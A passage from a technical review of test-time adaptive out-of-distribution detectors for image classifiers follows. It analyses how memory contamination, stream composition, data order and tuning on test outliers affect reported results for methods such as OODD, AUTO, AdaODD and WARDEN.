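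### OODD and AUTO on balanced streams

OODD, which Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *OODD*, stores outliers without changing the network. Its dictionary is a priority queue, a list that always keeps the most extreme entries. When it is full, a new image enters only if it looks more OOD than the least OOD-looking image in the queue, which it replaces. To avoid starting empty, the dictionary also contains low-confidence crops of training images as artificial outliers. The score is

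S(x) = (similarity to stored ID examples) − (similarity to stored outliers),

where each similarity is the cosine of the angle between feature vectors, taken at a chosen rank among the nearest examples.

The test order could inflate the result. For example, suppose an ID image tested at the start has a similarity of 0.9 to the ID examples and 0.5 to the artificial outliers, so it scores 0.4. If it were tested after the dictionary had filled with real outliers, its similarity to them would be 0.6 and it would score 0.3. A new outlier tested at that point has a similarity of 0.7 to the ID examples and 0.9 to the stored outliers, so it scores −0.2. If both images were tested at that point, their scores would differ by 0.5. In the standard order, the ID image keeps its early score and the gap is 0.6, so only 0.1 of the gap comes from the order.

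Most of OODD's gain on CIFAR-100 seems to be real too, since AUROC rose by about 0.11 in both the original tests and those of Lee and colleagues. In the original tests, on datasets unlike CIFAR-100, OODD raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.936 and reduced FPR95 from 54% to 25%. When Lee and colleagues ran both detectors on half-ID batches and computed the metrics within each batch, AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.919 and FPR95 fell from 71% to 33%.

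The networks and some of the OOD datasets differed, so the agreement may be partly coincidental. Some of the gain may also come from the artificial outliers rather than from adaptation. But leakage through an all-OOD stream cannot have produced the second result. In Lee and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, OODD again improved on the nearest-neighbour detector (AUROC 0.869 against 0.759) but only equalled the plain confidence score.

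Half the images in those batches were outliers, which favours a dictionary of supposed outliers. Balachandran's 2026 experiments test what similar dictionaries store when outliers are rare.

AUTO had used test streams that were half ID for both CIFAR datasets as early as 2023. Yang and colleagues gave the method one image at a time, so it could not use information from other images in a batch. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, its average FPR95 was 11.85%, compared with 83.53% for the frozen confidence score.

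Several parts of AUTO's design limit forgetting on such a stream. Besides training on stored ID images and penalising departures from the original predictions, it updates only the last block of feature layers. It also adjusts the lower margin, below which an image counts as an outlier. Whenever a score falls below this margin, AUTO averages it with the earlier ones:

new margin = (M × old margin + new score)/(M + 1),

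where M is the number of supposed outliers so far. Only scores below the margin enter the average, so the margin can fall but never rise. This helps to keep ID images out of the supposed outliers when all scores decline.

The safeguards did not always preserve accuracy. With a ResNet-34 network, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 77.51% to 77.90%, but with a Wide ResNet it fell from 75.84% to 73.71%. Because the streams were balanced, a shift of all scores alone is unlikely to explain AUTO's gain in detection. But these tests all used the same mix, so they don't show how the gain depends on the share of outliers.

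### When the outliers change

A stream can also change in the kind of outlier it contains. *TINS* tested this by running the four OOD datasets one after another without clearing the bank. For Textures, the position in the sequence mattered a great deal:

| Sequence | FPR95 on Textures, without buffer | With buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Textures first | 10.12% | 10.09% |
| Places, then Textures | 33.21% | 22.75% |
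| SUN, Places, then Textures | 37.73% | 23.71% |
| iNaturalist, SUN, Places, then Textures | 37.18% | 22.84% |

The buffer stores descriptions rejected by the full bank and periodically resubmits some of them. It recovered about half the loss. Places was much less affected. With the buffer on, its FPR95 was between 12.3% and 12.8% at every position.

AdaODD showed the opposite effect, doing much better on Textures after three other datasets, perhaps partly because it rejected more inputs of every kind. It also keeps every outlier it stores, while *TINS* has a limited bank and gives priority to descriptions far from the ID classes, so outliers from scenes can take up space needed for descriptions of textures.

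The sequence experiment therefore measures how quickly a detector's memory becomes outdated, as well as any drift. TINS's FPR95 across the sequences averaged 9.60% with the buffer and 14.11% without it, compared with 6.72% when it started afresh on each dataset. Resetting a detector between datasets can hide this increase in FPR95, just as it hides forgetting.

When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of different digits among the house numbers from two to ten, ROSETTA's OSCR stayed between 81.4 and 81.9. DART performed adequately with two OOD datasets in the same batch, but its AUROC fell to 0.681 when Lee and colleagues mixed all five, probably because a single average describes outliers poorly when they have little in common.

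### Detectors that use the whole batch

Some detectors can read the composition of a stream without remembering anything. The simplest example is batch normalisation with the batch's own averages, which Song and colleagues used:

normalised value = (value − batch mean)/(batch standard deviation).

Suppose a feature is distributed as in the earlier Gaussian example, with ID values around 0 (standard deviation 1) and OOD values around 2 (standard deviation 1/2). The feature's value for an ID photograph of a truck is 0. In a large all-ID batch, its normalised value is also 0. If half the batch is OOD, the batch mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.27, so the normalised value becomes −0.78. If the photograph is the only ID image in the batch, the normalised value is −4. The photograph and the network's weights are the same in all three cases.

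Song and colleagues put ID and OOD images in separate batches, which leaked the label through normalisation. Mixing the images removes this leak because both kinds then go through the same normalisation, but it doesn't restore the values that a frozen network would have computed.

Zhao and colleagues report results for a method that isolates this effect by recomputing the normalisation from each test batch without training any weights. Its OSCR fell from 49.9 to 47.1 as the OOD share rose from 17% to 50%, while the frozen network's OSCR hardly changed. Because the method has no learned state that could drift, the composition of the batches is the most likely cause.

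Li and Shelhamer compared types of normalisation by running SAR on different networks. As the OOD share rose from 25% to 75%, classification accuracy fell by 11 points with batch normalisation and by 7 with group normalisation. Group normalisation handles each image separately, so other images in the batch can't have caused the 7-point loss through normalisation, and SAR's weight updates are a more likely cause. A third network, with layer normalisation, gained a point, but it was a transformer, unlike the other two, so the gain can't be credited to normalisation alone.

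Group tests use the batch more explicitly. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) proposed testing whether a group of inputs is typical of the training distribution. Their test averages −log p(x) over the group, where p(x) is the probability density that a model assigns to input x, and compares the result with the average expected for ID data. It flags the group if the two differ by more than a set tolerance in either direction, so it can also catch outliers to which the model assigns unusually high density.

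Averaging makes small differences easy to detect. Suppose ID and OOD scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 0.5 apart. For single images, AUROC is 0.64. For averages over groups of 100 images that are all ID or all OOD, the standard deviation is 0.1 and AUROC is above 0.999. If every group is instead half ID and half OOD, and each image receives its group's average as its score, AUROC falls to 0.5.

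The near-perfect result is valid if the task is to judge whole groups, such as deciding whether a camera has been sending unfamiliar pictures all morning. But someone must first sort the images into pure groups, so the result is not comparable with the AUROC of a detector that must judge each photograph alone.

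## Measurements of wrongly stored examples in detector memories

The mixed-stream experiments measured how well detectors worked, but not what they had stored. In July 2026, Balachandran measured both, mostly on streams with few outliers. He found that when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the entries in a memory of supposed outliers were in-distribution.

### Streams and memories

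The study covers 96 settings, each a combination of a network, an ID dataset and an OOD dataset. The networks are image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, general-purpose image networks, a text network and a network for scanned documents. Balachandran kept only settings in which a frozen nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.995, which left room for adaptation to improve or worsen detection.

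In each setting, outliers made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived either in random order or in unbroken blocks, called bursts. With five random seeds, this gave 3,840 streams. The detectors received 64 inputs at a time.

He simulated two kinds of memory. An "OODD-style" dictionary stores the most OOD-looking inputs in each batch, and an "AdaODD-style" bank stores the most ID-looking ones. Each must store a fixed fraction of every batch, whatever the batch contains, and discards its oldest entries when full.

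After the main experiments, he reran all 3,840 streams with five new seeds. This guards against lucky random draws, but it uses the same 96 settings, so it can't show whether the results extend to other data.

### The model of impurity

Impurity, written ρ, is the share of a memory's entries that the detector stored under the wrong label. If a batch adds k entries, w of them wrong, and the memory then holds n entries, the new impurity is

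ρ_new = ρ_old + (k/n) × (w/k − ρ_old).

Impurity therefore moves towards the share of mistakes among the newest entries. For example, a memory of 90 entries with 18 mistakes has an impurity of 20%. If it gains ten entries, five of them wrong, impurity rises to 23%.

The model assumes that the chance of a wrong admission depends on the current impurity:

q(ρ) = a + bρ.

Here a is the chance of a mistake when the memory is clean, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes lead to new ones. In a dictionary of supposed outliers, b can be positive because a wrongly stored photograph of a truck makes other trucks look more OOD. Impurity stops changing when new entries are exactly as impure as the old ones, so that q(ρ) = ρ. The solution is

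ρ* = a/(1 − b),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

For OOD dictionaries on streams that were half OOD, Balachandran measured a = 0.02 and b = 0.90, so impurity settles at 0.02/0.10, or 20%. The share of new entries that are wrong is 2% when the memory is clean, 11% at 10% impurity, 20% at 20% impurity, and 47% at 50% impurity. Because 47% is below 50%, a memory that starts half wrong gradually becomes cleaner.

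In the document network, impurity instead rises to 100%. The network's coefficients, averaged over all four OOD shares, are a = 0.066 and b = 0.944. This means 6.6% of new entries are wrong when the memory is clean, 54% when half of it is wrong, and 92% when 90% of it is wrong. New entries are always wrong more often than those already stored, so impurity keeps rising until it reaches 100%. The formula gives 1.18, which is above the maximum possible impurity of 1. If b were 1 or more, even a tiny a would eventually lead to complete contamination.

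The coefficients depend heavily on the share of outliers:

| OOD share π | a | b | Predicted final impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Memories of supposed outliers are most contaminated, and become contaminated fastest, when there are fewest outliers to store. In the model, once a memory is full, the gap between its impurity and the final value is multiplied by 1 − γ(1 − b) with each batch, where γ is the share of entries replaced. If each batch replaces 10% of the entries, the gap halves in about 7 batches at π = 1% but takes about 69 at π = 50%.

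Balachandran writes that every setting he measured leads to complete contamination. His coefficients for the four families support this only for documents. For the other three, they give a final impurity of 85% to 87%.

### Feedback or a quota

When Balachandran combined the streams with different OOD shares, the slope b was close to 0.95 in every family. He compares b to the reproduction number of an epidemic, and by that comparison these detectors are nearly critical. But a slope near 1 can appear without any feedback.

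If 97% of new entries are wrong in one stream and 20% in another, whatever the memories contain, the memories will settle at 97% and 20% impurity. On a graph of new mistakes against current impurity, the two streams lie on a line with slope 1, although mistakes don't cause further mistakes in either. Bursts can have the same effect within a single stream, since a long run of ID inputs fills the memory with mistakes and also makes the next admission wrong. The coefficients in the table avoid the first problem by treating each OOD share separately. Balachandran attributes the common slope to the fixed-fraction rule rather than to the networks.

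A more direct test would be to put wrong examples into a memory and see whether they multiply. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) reports a similar test on a classifier that stores up to 16 examples per class. In memories that started with only wrong examples, the share of wrong examples fell steadily. This was a classification task, so the result shows only that wrong examples in a memory do not always lead to more of them.

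When outliers are rare, the quota alone accounts for most of the impurity. If a detector must store 10% of each batch, one of the rates that Balachandran tried, it stores 7 of 64 inputs. At π = 1%, a batch contains 0.64 outliers on average. Even a detector that ranked every outlier above every ID input would have to fill the other 6.36 places with ID inputs, so 91% of its entries would be wrong. The same calculation for other streams gives the minimum share of wrong admissions:

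| OOD share π | Random order | Outliers only in all-OOD batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 55% | 95% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |

The random-order column is close to Balachandran's measured values of a. The other column suggests that an impurity above 90% on bursty streams with few outliers is about what a perfect detector would have under the same quota. The measured impurity therefore comes mainly from storing something from every batch, and only partly from the detector's errors.

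Balachandran also reports that the model correctly predicted the critical OOD share in all 96 settings. He defines this share as the smallest at which the final impurity reaches one half. Impurity is highest when outliers are rarest, so the predicted and observed values are both about 1%, the smallest share he tested, and their agreement is weak evidence for the model.

### What contamination did to detection

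On bursty streams with at most 10% OOD inputs, the OOD dictionaries reduced AUROC by an average of 0.163 compared with the frozen detector. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as the maximum, but the body gives it as the mean.) At π = 1%, all 96 settings did worse, one by 0.41. In the replication, the average loss was 0.114, with 84% of streams harmed and an impurity of 93%. The size of the loss therefore varies between sets of seeds, but the dictionaries seem to lower AUROC reliably.

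The ID memories lost much less, 0.026 on average and 0.028 in the replication. Their task is easier on such streams because the most ID-looking inputs in a mostly ID batch are almost always ID. The median loss was only 0.002, so a minority of streams account for most of the average.

The quota also affected the loss. In a smaller test with 12 settings and bursty streams, Balachandran varied the fraction of each batch that the detectors had to store:

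| Fraction stored | Mean AUROC loss, OOD dictionary | Mean AUROC loss, ID memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.082 | −0.001 |
| 10% | 0.151 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.286 | 0.010 |
| 30% | 0.307 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.367 | 0.019 |

Even the smallest quota caused a loss, but a dictionary that stored half of each batch lost more than four times as much. Bursts did much less damage in Li and Shelhamer's experiments, where at least half of each stream was OOD and the methods changed the network's weights instead of storing examples in a memory.

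Rerunning the ID data at the old threshold would not reveal that the contaminated dictionaries had failed. The detectors were supposed to flag 10% of ID inputs, but those with OOD dictionaries flagged almost nothing. A tester would therefore see nearly all the ID data accepted and might conclude that adaptation had done no harm. Recomputing AUROC from the final state, with new ID and OOD inputs, would reveal the loss in performance.

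How much performance a detector loses depends on more than the proportion of wrongly stored examples in its memory. Two studies of industrial inspection show this for memories that researchers fill with normal examples before the test. In *When More References Hurt* (2026), a study of steel defects, researchers replaced 256 of the 51,200 image patches in a clean memory, or 0.5%, with patches showing defects. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection that is sensitive to false alarms, fell by 0.027, from 0.103 to 0.076. Raising the contamination to 20% lowered it by only a further 0.017, to 0.059.

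Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, filtered out suspicious training images before they built the memory. This reduced contamination from between 4% and 9% to almost zero, and detection improved in all 12 comparisons. When they loosened the filter to keep 80% of the images instead of 50%, detection improved again in all 12 comparisons, although contamination rose in 11 of them.

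Chae and colleagues also found that the rule for choosing examples strongly affects how many defects are stored. A common rule picks patches that are as different as possible from those already chosen, so that a small memory covers the whole range of normal appearance. Because defects are rare and unusual, this rule over-represented them by a factor of 16 to 41, while random choice stored them roughly in proportion to their frequency. A detector that stores the most unusual inputs from a stream of ID data runs a similar risk in reverse, because it collects the rarest ID inputs.

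### Admission against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, decides what to store without using the memory. It compares each new input with a frozen reserve of 1,500 ID examples, using the frozen detector's score. Stored mistakes can no longer make new mistakes more likely, so b is zero by design.

The comparison gives each input a p-value:

p = (1 + number of reserve examples at least as unusual)/1,501.

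WARDEN converts this to a measure of evidence, e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9), which is large for very unusual inputs. With batches of 64 and a target of at most 10% wrong admissions, it stores the k most unusual inputs, where k is the largest number for which each of those inputs has e ≥ 640/k. If no k meets this condition, it stores nothing.

An input more unusual than the entire reserve has p = 1/1,501 and e of about 72. Since the rule requires 640/k to be at most 72, at least nine such inputs must arrive in the same batch before WARDEN stores any of them. At π = 10%, only about one shuffled batch in five contains nine or more outliers, and at π = 1% almost none do. WARDEN therefore hardly ever learns from outliers unless they arrive in a burst.

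The rule kept impurity at or below 11.1% in the main experiments. In the replication, impurity exceeded that level only in six memories, each with fewer than ten entries. WARDEN's AUROC equalled the frozen detector's on every stream, but only because WARDEN still ranks inputs by the frozen score. The memory triggers a second alarm when an input is close to stored outliers.

The second alarm did not raise the median detection rate, and it used half of WARDEN's 10% allowance for false alarms. A frozen detector with the full allowance caught more outliers than WARDEN, by a median of 11 percentage points. WARDEN's false alarm rate was lower (about 6% against 10%), but a user could also lower the frozen detector's rate by setting a stricter threshold.

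WARDEN also needs a reserve that matches current ID data. In these experiments the reserve came from held-out test data, which met this condition. A reserve of training examples would be easier to obtain, but if the ID data had changed since training, more ID inputs would look unusual enough to store.

A clean memory doesn't guarantee detection either. Balachandran simulated an attacker who moves each outlier's features part of the way towards the nearest ID example in the reserve. Impurity stayed below 1%, but the detection rate fell from 62% to 22% when the features moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% when they moved three quarters.

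### ID drift that looks like outliers

No admission rule can separate outliers from unusual in-distribution inputs if the two are identical. Balachandran's 69% limit for one such case follows from simple counting.

Two hypothetical situations each involve 10,000 inputs, and the tail is the most unusual 10% of the original ID distribution. In the first situation, all the inputs are ID, but the ID data have drifted and 1,450 inputs now fall in the tail. In the second, the ID data have not changed, and the inputs consist of 9,500 ID inputs, of which 950 fall in the tail, and 500 outliers that look exactly like tail inputs. The tail again contains 1,450 inputs, with the same distribution as in the first situation.

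Without labels the two streams look the same, so a detector that may flag at most 10% of ID inputs in the first situation can flag at most 1,000 inputs in either one, which is 69% of the tail. The outliers in the second situation are spread through the tail in the same way as everything else there, so it catches at most 69% of them. With α for the permitted false alarm rate, the general limit is

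α/(π + α(1 − π)).

For α = 10%, the limit is 92% when π is 1% and 53% when it is 10%.

The example also shows that no one can tell from the unlabelled stream alone how many entries in a detector's memory are correct. If the detector stores inputs from the tail as outliers, none of its entries are correct in the first situation, and about a third (500 of 1,450) are correct in the second.

Fresh inputs known to be ID would show whether the ID data had drifted. About 14.5% of them would fall in the tail if it had, and 10% if it had not. Old benchmark images would fall in the tail 10% of the time in both cases, which is a reason to run ID reevaluation on recently collected ID data when a detector is in use.

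The theorem describes a worst case, and house numbers are much easier to tell from trucks than the outliers in this example. Drift itself was common in Balachandran's data, though. It mainly changed the spread of the features, so correcting their averages did not help. Correcting both averages and spreads using true ID data removed about 75% of the excess false alarms, compared with about 38% when the same correction was estimated from the stream.

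### How published memories differ

The simulated memories are simpler than the detectors they are named after. AdaODD uses a margin instead of a quota, so it may store few or no images as outliers when a batch contains only ID images. With its loosest margin and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it would wrongly store about 3 images from an all-ID batch of 64, compared with 7 under a 10% quota.

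However, AdaODD scores each image against its own growing memory, so an ID image stored by mistake could push similar ID images past the margin, as in Balachandran's model. The simulated "AdaODD-style" memory stores no supposed outliers, so its small losses are weak evidence about this feedback.

OODD, developed by Yang and colleagues, also differs in that it ranks candidates for its dictionary by their similarity to a fixed set of ID examples. The dictionary affects the final score but not which examples are stored, so wrongly stored examples cannot cause more storage errors through the score. In this respect the published method already follows the principle behind WARDEN, although it has no minimum standard for admission.

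OODD's queue also keeps the most extreme inputs it has seen, whereas the simulated dictionary keeps the most recent. If a burst of outliers fills a 128-entry dictionary and a long run of ID inputs follows, the simulated dictionary loses all its outliers within 19 batches at 7 new entries per batch. OODD's queue would probably keep most of them.

OODD's dictionary can still become contaminated if it has more slots than there are outliers. Yang and colleagues ran one test with 10,000 ImageNet-200 images and 100 outliers in random order. They normally use a dictionary with 2,048 slots for this dataset, so when it was full, at least 95% of its entries could not be real outliers from the stream. They report that AUROC became stable after the first few batches. In another test, very large dictionaries collected more ID images and detected outliers less well. A smaller dictionary is therefore an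 obvious protection for OODD, and the contamination can be explained without feedback.

The simulated dictionary is closer to the detector that Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DynProto*. DynProto keeps a separate store of supposed outliers for each ID class and replaces the oldest entry when a store is full. It first uses a frozen detector to choose entries, then switches to its own score, which depends on the outliers already stored. It sets a new cutoff for each batch by dividing the scores into two groups, so a batch of ID images can still produce supposed outliers even though there is no fixed quota.

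DynProto's FPR95 rose from 4.10% with 100 outliers for every ID input to 67.00% with 500 ID inputs for every outlier. Adding artificial noise samples kept ID inputs out of the stores, perhaps because the noise gave each batch a real second group. This pattern fits Balachandran's results, but the FPR95 figures alone do not show how much of the rise came from feedback and how much from a shortage of outliers.

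An adaptive detector can still outperform a frozen one when outliers are rare. On the SUN stream with 50 ID images for every outlier, the adaptive detector in *TINS* had an FPR95 of 12.22%, well below the frozen NegLabel's 20.53%.

### Why the reported gains differ

Balachandran found almost no benefit from adaptation even when the stored examples were correct. Adding thousands of true ID examples to an ID memory changed AUROC by less than 0.005, and clean dictionaries of outliers made detection worse. Published gains are often much larger. Zhang and colleagues report that AdaODD raised the average AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.942 to 0.982 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.850 to 0.947 on ImageNet. OODD's gains over the same kind of detector ranged from 0.003 to 0.112 across eight comparisons.

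The figure of 0.005 is consistent with these results because it concerns extra ID examples, and a detector that already has 50,000 training images gains little from a few thousand more of the same kind. AdaODD and OODD gain mainly from stored outliers. On ImageNet-200 with outliers unlike the ID images, Yang and colleagues found that the queue of test images alone raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.955, while a fixed set of artificial outliers lowered it to 0.889.

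The finding about clean OOD dictionaries is harder to reconcile with OODD. Scarce outliers can't fully explain it, because Balachandran's appendix includes streams that were half OOD. On these streams WARDEN had plenty of outliers to learn from and its memory remained nearly pure, but the second alarm raised the median detection rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The alarm went off in 31% of the streams, and it caught more outliers per false alarm than a looser threshold on the frozen score in only 28% of those.

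Yet OODD clearly improved AUROC on CIFAR-100 in Lee and colleagues' tests, which also used half-OOD batches. One difference is that OODD's stored outliers can change the whole ranking, while WARDEN's can only trigger the second alarm.

Balachandran's features may also have left less for a dictionary to add, because he whitened them, rescaling them so that ID training data vary equally in every direction. Suppose ID inputs have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and an outlier lies 2 from the mean in the second. In the original features, ordinary variation in the first direction easily hides this deviation. After whitening, the outlier is 4 standard deviations from the mean in the second direction, and a frozen distance score is much more likely to detect it. Yang and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1 but do not whiten, so their stored outliers could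 add information that whitening already gave Balachandran's frozen detector.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Settling it would require running OODD's own queue on the same streams with and without whitening, and comparing each version with a frozen detector that uses the same features.

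## Audits of published tests: data order, tuning data and overlapping classes

A published FPR95 for an adaptive detector is hard to interpret without knowing the order of the test data. *TINS* reports an FPR95 for InterNeg of 14% on a shuffled stream and 4% when the ID images came first. Two detectors from different papers can therefore have very different FPR95s only because their test data came in different orders.

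### Six published protocols

Six detectors from 2024 to 2026 show how much test descriptions vary. One is OODD, which uses a dictionary of supposed outliers. *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RTL, which fits a linear regression to predict a frozen detector's scores from the network's features, then uses the predictions as new scores. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdaptOD for classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. AdaptOD keeps a running average of the classifier's outputs on the images it flags.

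The other three date from 2026. *DCAC*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, stores uncertain images separately for each predicted class and reduces the classifier's confidence in new images that resemble them. CoEvo, from *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* by Tang, Liu and colleagues, updates one store of words and another of images. *TTL* learns text prompts that describe the outliers.

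The table is based on the papers and their supplements (for TTL, the supplement alone). "Unclear" means that the description does not give enough information to decide. Several of these detectors have released code, which might resolve the unclear entries.

| Detector | ID and OOD inputs | Order stated | Reset between OOD datasets | ID and OOD scored in the same state | ID data re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
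| RTL, whole test set at once | Mixed | Has no effect | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| RTL, batch by batch | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | None described |
| AdaptOD | One combined set | No | Unclear | No | None described |
| OODD, main results | Unclear | No | Probably | No | None described |
| DCAC | Mixed | Yes, shuffled | Unclear | No, but in similar states | None described |
| CoEvo | Probably mixed | No | Unclear | No | None described |
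| TTL | Probably mixed | Yes, shuffled | Unclear | No, but probably in similar states | None described |

RTL's main version is the only one that data order cannot affect. It fits one regression to all the test images and scores every image with it, so its ID scores already come from the final state. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the plain confidence score's average FPR95 from 51.37% to 12.30%. The version that updates the regression after every 32 images reached 15.06%. If a favourable order had inflated this second result, the updating version would probably have beaten the main one. Fan and colleagues combined 2,000 outliers from each OOD dataset with the CIFAR test set, so these figures apply to streams that are about 17% OOD.

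AdaptOD is more sensitive to the order of the images. Each class contributes e^f/(1 + P) to an image's score, where f is the classifier's output for that class and P is the average of e^f over the images flagged so far. If e^f is 12, the contribution is 4 when P is 2 and 3 when P is 3. The same photograph can therefore score lower late in the stream than early. The proportion of outliers, π, also varies between tests. Miao and colleagues used 10,000 ID images with 5,640 images of textures in one test and with 35,195 scenes in another, so π ranged from 36% to 78%.

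One control experiment puts a limit on how much AdaptOD could gain from correct pseudo-labels. Updating P with the true outliers instead of the flagged images lowered FPR95 by only another 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points on each of three ID datasets, compared with the 2.9 to 7.1 points from adaptation itself. An all-OOD stream would supply the same kind of correct labels, so that form of leakage is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The control does not rule out a contribution from drift.

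Miao and colleagues also tested AUTO and AdaODD, and found much smaller gains than the original papers reported. Across five ways of training the network, AdaODD never lowered the average FPR95 by more than 2.5 points on their two CIFAR datasets. Zhang and colleagues had reported a reduction of more than 18 points on CIFAR-10. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to leakage. Miao and colleagues used unbalanced training data, included OOD datasets close to the ID classes, and started from networks most of which had already been trained on other outliers.

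For CoEvo, Tang and colleagues varied the mix from 100 ID images with 10,000 outliers to 10,000 ID images with 100 outliers. They define FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted, but their figures appear to be the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers, which is OpenOOD's convention. With 100 ID images, the results for all five detectors are whole percentages, and with 1,000 ID images they are all multiples of 0.1%, as shares of ID images would be. With 100 outliers, shares of outliers would also have to be whole percentages, but the results are not.

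On that reading, CoEvo wrongly flagged 17% of the 100 ID images when outliers were most common, compared with 5.27% when there were as many ID images as outliers. The standard error of the first figure is about 4 percentage points, so chance probably does not explain the difference. A detector that benefited mainly from an abundance of outliers should have wrongly flagged a smaller share of ID images when outliers were most common.

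The supplement to TTL reports AUROCs of 0.973, 0.972 and 0.973 for three random data orders. This close agreement suggests that the result does not depend on a lucky order, but it provides little evidence about label leakage, because every shuffle contains the same mix of ID and OOD images and spreads them in the same way.

Differences in protocol also complicate comparisons between detectors. Wu and colleagues shuffled ID and OOD images together, using five random seeds. They compare their results on a vision-language model with figures for OODD that exactly match those in OODD's own paper, and so probably come from there. In their main table, DCAC has an average FPR95 of 14.32% and OODD 24.79%, but the two methods build on different frozen detectors. When Wu and colleagues built DCAC on the same one as OODD, a confidence score called MCM, its FPR95 was 24.25%, a lead of about half a point,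 which is small enough for the order of the data to reverse.

### The running order in OpenOOD

OpenOOD's evaluation code follows the standard test order, with the ID test images first, then the near-OOD datasets, then the far-OOD ones. It runs the same detector on all of them without resetting it.

An adaptive detector added to the benchmark would therefore be open to label leakage and would carry its state from one OOD dataset to the next. If its scoring routine includes the update, it would start adapting during the ID phase, when every image it stored as an outlier would be in-distribution.

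OODD shows why the net effect is hard to predict. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, its queue holds 128 entries. The most unusual of the 9,000 ID images, such as odd photographs of trucks or birds, would fill the queue and lower the scores of similar ID images, making detection worse. Real outliers would then displace many of these ID images and lower the scores of later outliers, improving detection.

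Yang and colleagues tested OODD on OpenOOD's datasets but do not state the data order used for their main results. One clue is another experiment, in which they ran three OOD datasets one after another without clearing the dictionary, using CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The figures are FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD dataset | Main results | First in the sequence | Second or third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 35.75 | 35.33 | 42.40 and 45.42 |
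| Places | 50.55 | 50.60 | 53.61 and 58.63 |
| SVHN | 9.44 | 8.12 | 17.76 and 18.68 |

The main results are close to those obtained when the same dataset came first, and well below those obtained when it came later. All three datasets come after several others in OpenOOD's order, so Yang and colleagues probably cleared the dictionary before each dataset instead of carrying it over. The comparison does not show whether they scored the ID images first or mixed them with the OOD images. OODD's gains on half-ID batches in Lee and colleagues' tests remain better evidence that its advantage does not depend on an all-OOD stream.

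### Tuning on the test outliers

A designer can also leak information about the outliers before the test begins, by choosing the detector settings that work best on the test data. Reevaluation does not reveal this, because a detector with settings chosen this way may accept ID images as often as before.

Suppose a designer tries 20 settings that are equally good overall, but their FPR95 on any one OOD dataset varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than average on that dataset, and this advantage will disappear on the next dataset.

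Frozen detectors had the same problem. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (2018), Shafaei, Schmidt and Little proposed fixing it with a test that uses three datasets. One supplies the ID inputs, a second supplies outliers for choosing the detector's settings, and a third supplies different outliers for the final test. For example, a detector tuned to recognise house numbers as outliers would be tested on textures.

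OODD's tuning only partly follows this design. Yang and colleagues chose the number of ID neighbours using OpenOOD's validation outliers, which come from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones. None of these images appears in the test, but both collections also supply test outliers, so results on those test sets benefit from tuning on the same kind of outlier. This does not affect OODD's largest gain, which is on the far-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, because those datasets do not include Tiny ImageNet.

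Tang and colleagues seem to have gone further with CoEvo. They plot its performance on the ImageNet benchmark against λ, here the weight that balances words and images, and use the best value, 0.8, for their main results on the same benchmark. They describe no separate validation set. The number of words added per image changed FPR95 by only about a point, so any leak through that setting must have been small.

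A designer can also give the detector some of the test outliers directly. Yang and colleagues disclose such an option for OODD, which starts the dictionary with a few samples from the same distribution as the test outliers. Wu and colleagues tried the same with DCAC, storing 800 images in advance. Neither group used this option for its main results, but both report its effect on FPR95, in per cent:

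| Outliers stored at the start | OODD, ImageNet-200, far-OOD | OODD, ImageNet-200, near-OOD | OODD, CIFAR-10, near-OOD | DCAC with MCM, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.47 | 53.85 | 37.38 | 24.25 |
| Crops of training images | 20.89 | 53.70 | 36.01 | 25.76 |
| Outliers from another source | 21.17 | 53.84 | 39.34 | 24.73 |
| Outliers from the test distribution | 16.83 | 48.64 | 37.97 | 21.53 |

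On ImageNet-200, starting OODD's dictionary with outliers like those in the test lowered its FPR95 by about 5 points compared with starting it empty. Part of the dictionary is permanent, so some of these samples can keep affecting scores throughout the test. Outliers from another source made almost no difference, so most of the improvement came from knowing what the test would contain. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD datasets, the matching outliers did not help.

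A hospital that already had scans of a new disease could reasonably store them this way. But a fair benchmark would compare the adaptive detector with a frozen one that has the same samples. A reader can check for this leak by finding out where the initial outliers came from, and a tester can replace them with outliers from another source, as both groups did.

### ID objects in OOD test sets

Some images that a benchmark labels OOD contain objects from the ID classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the OOD test sets commonly used with ImageNet and found that in some of them more than half the images contained such objects. For example, a street photograph from a collection of scenes may show a kind of car that is an ImageNet class.

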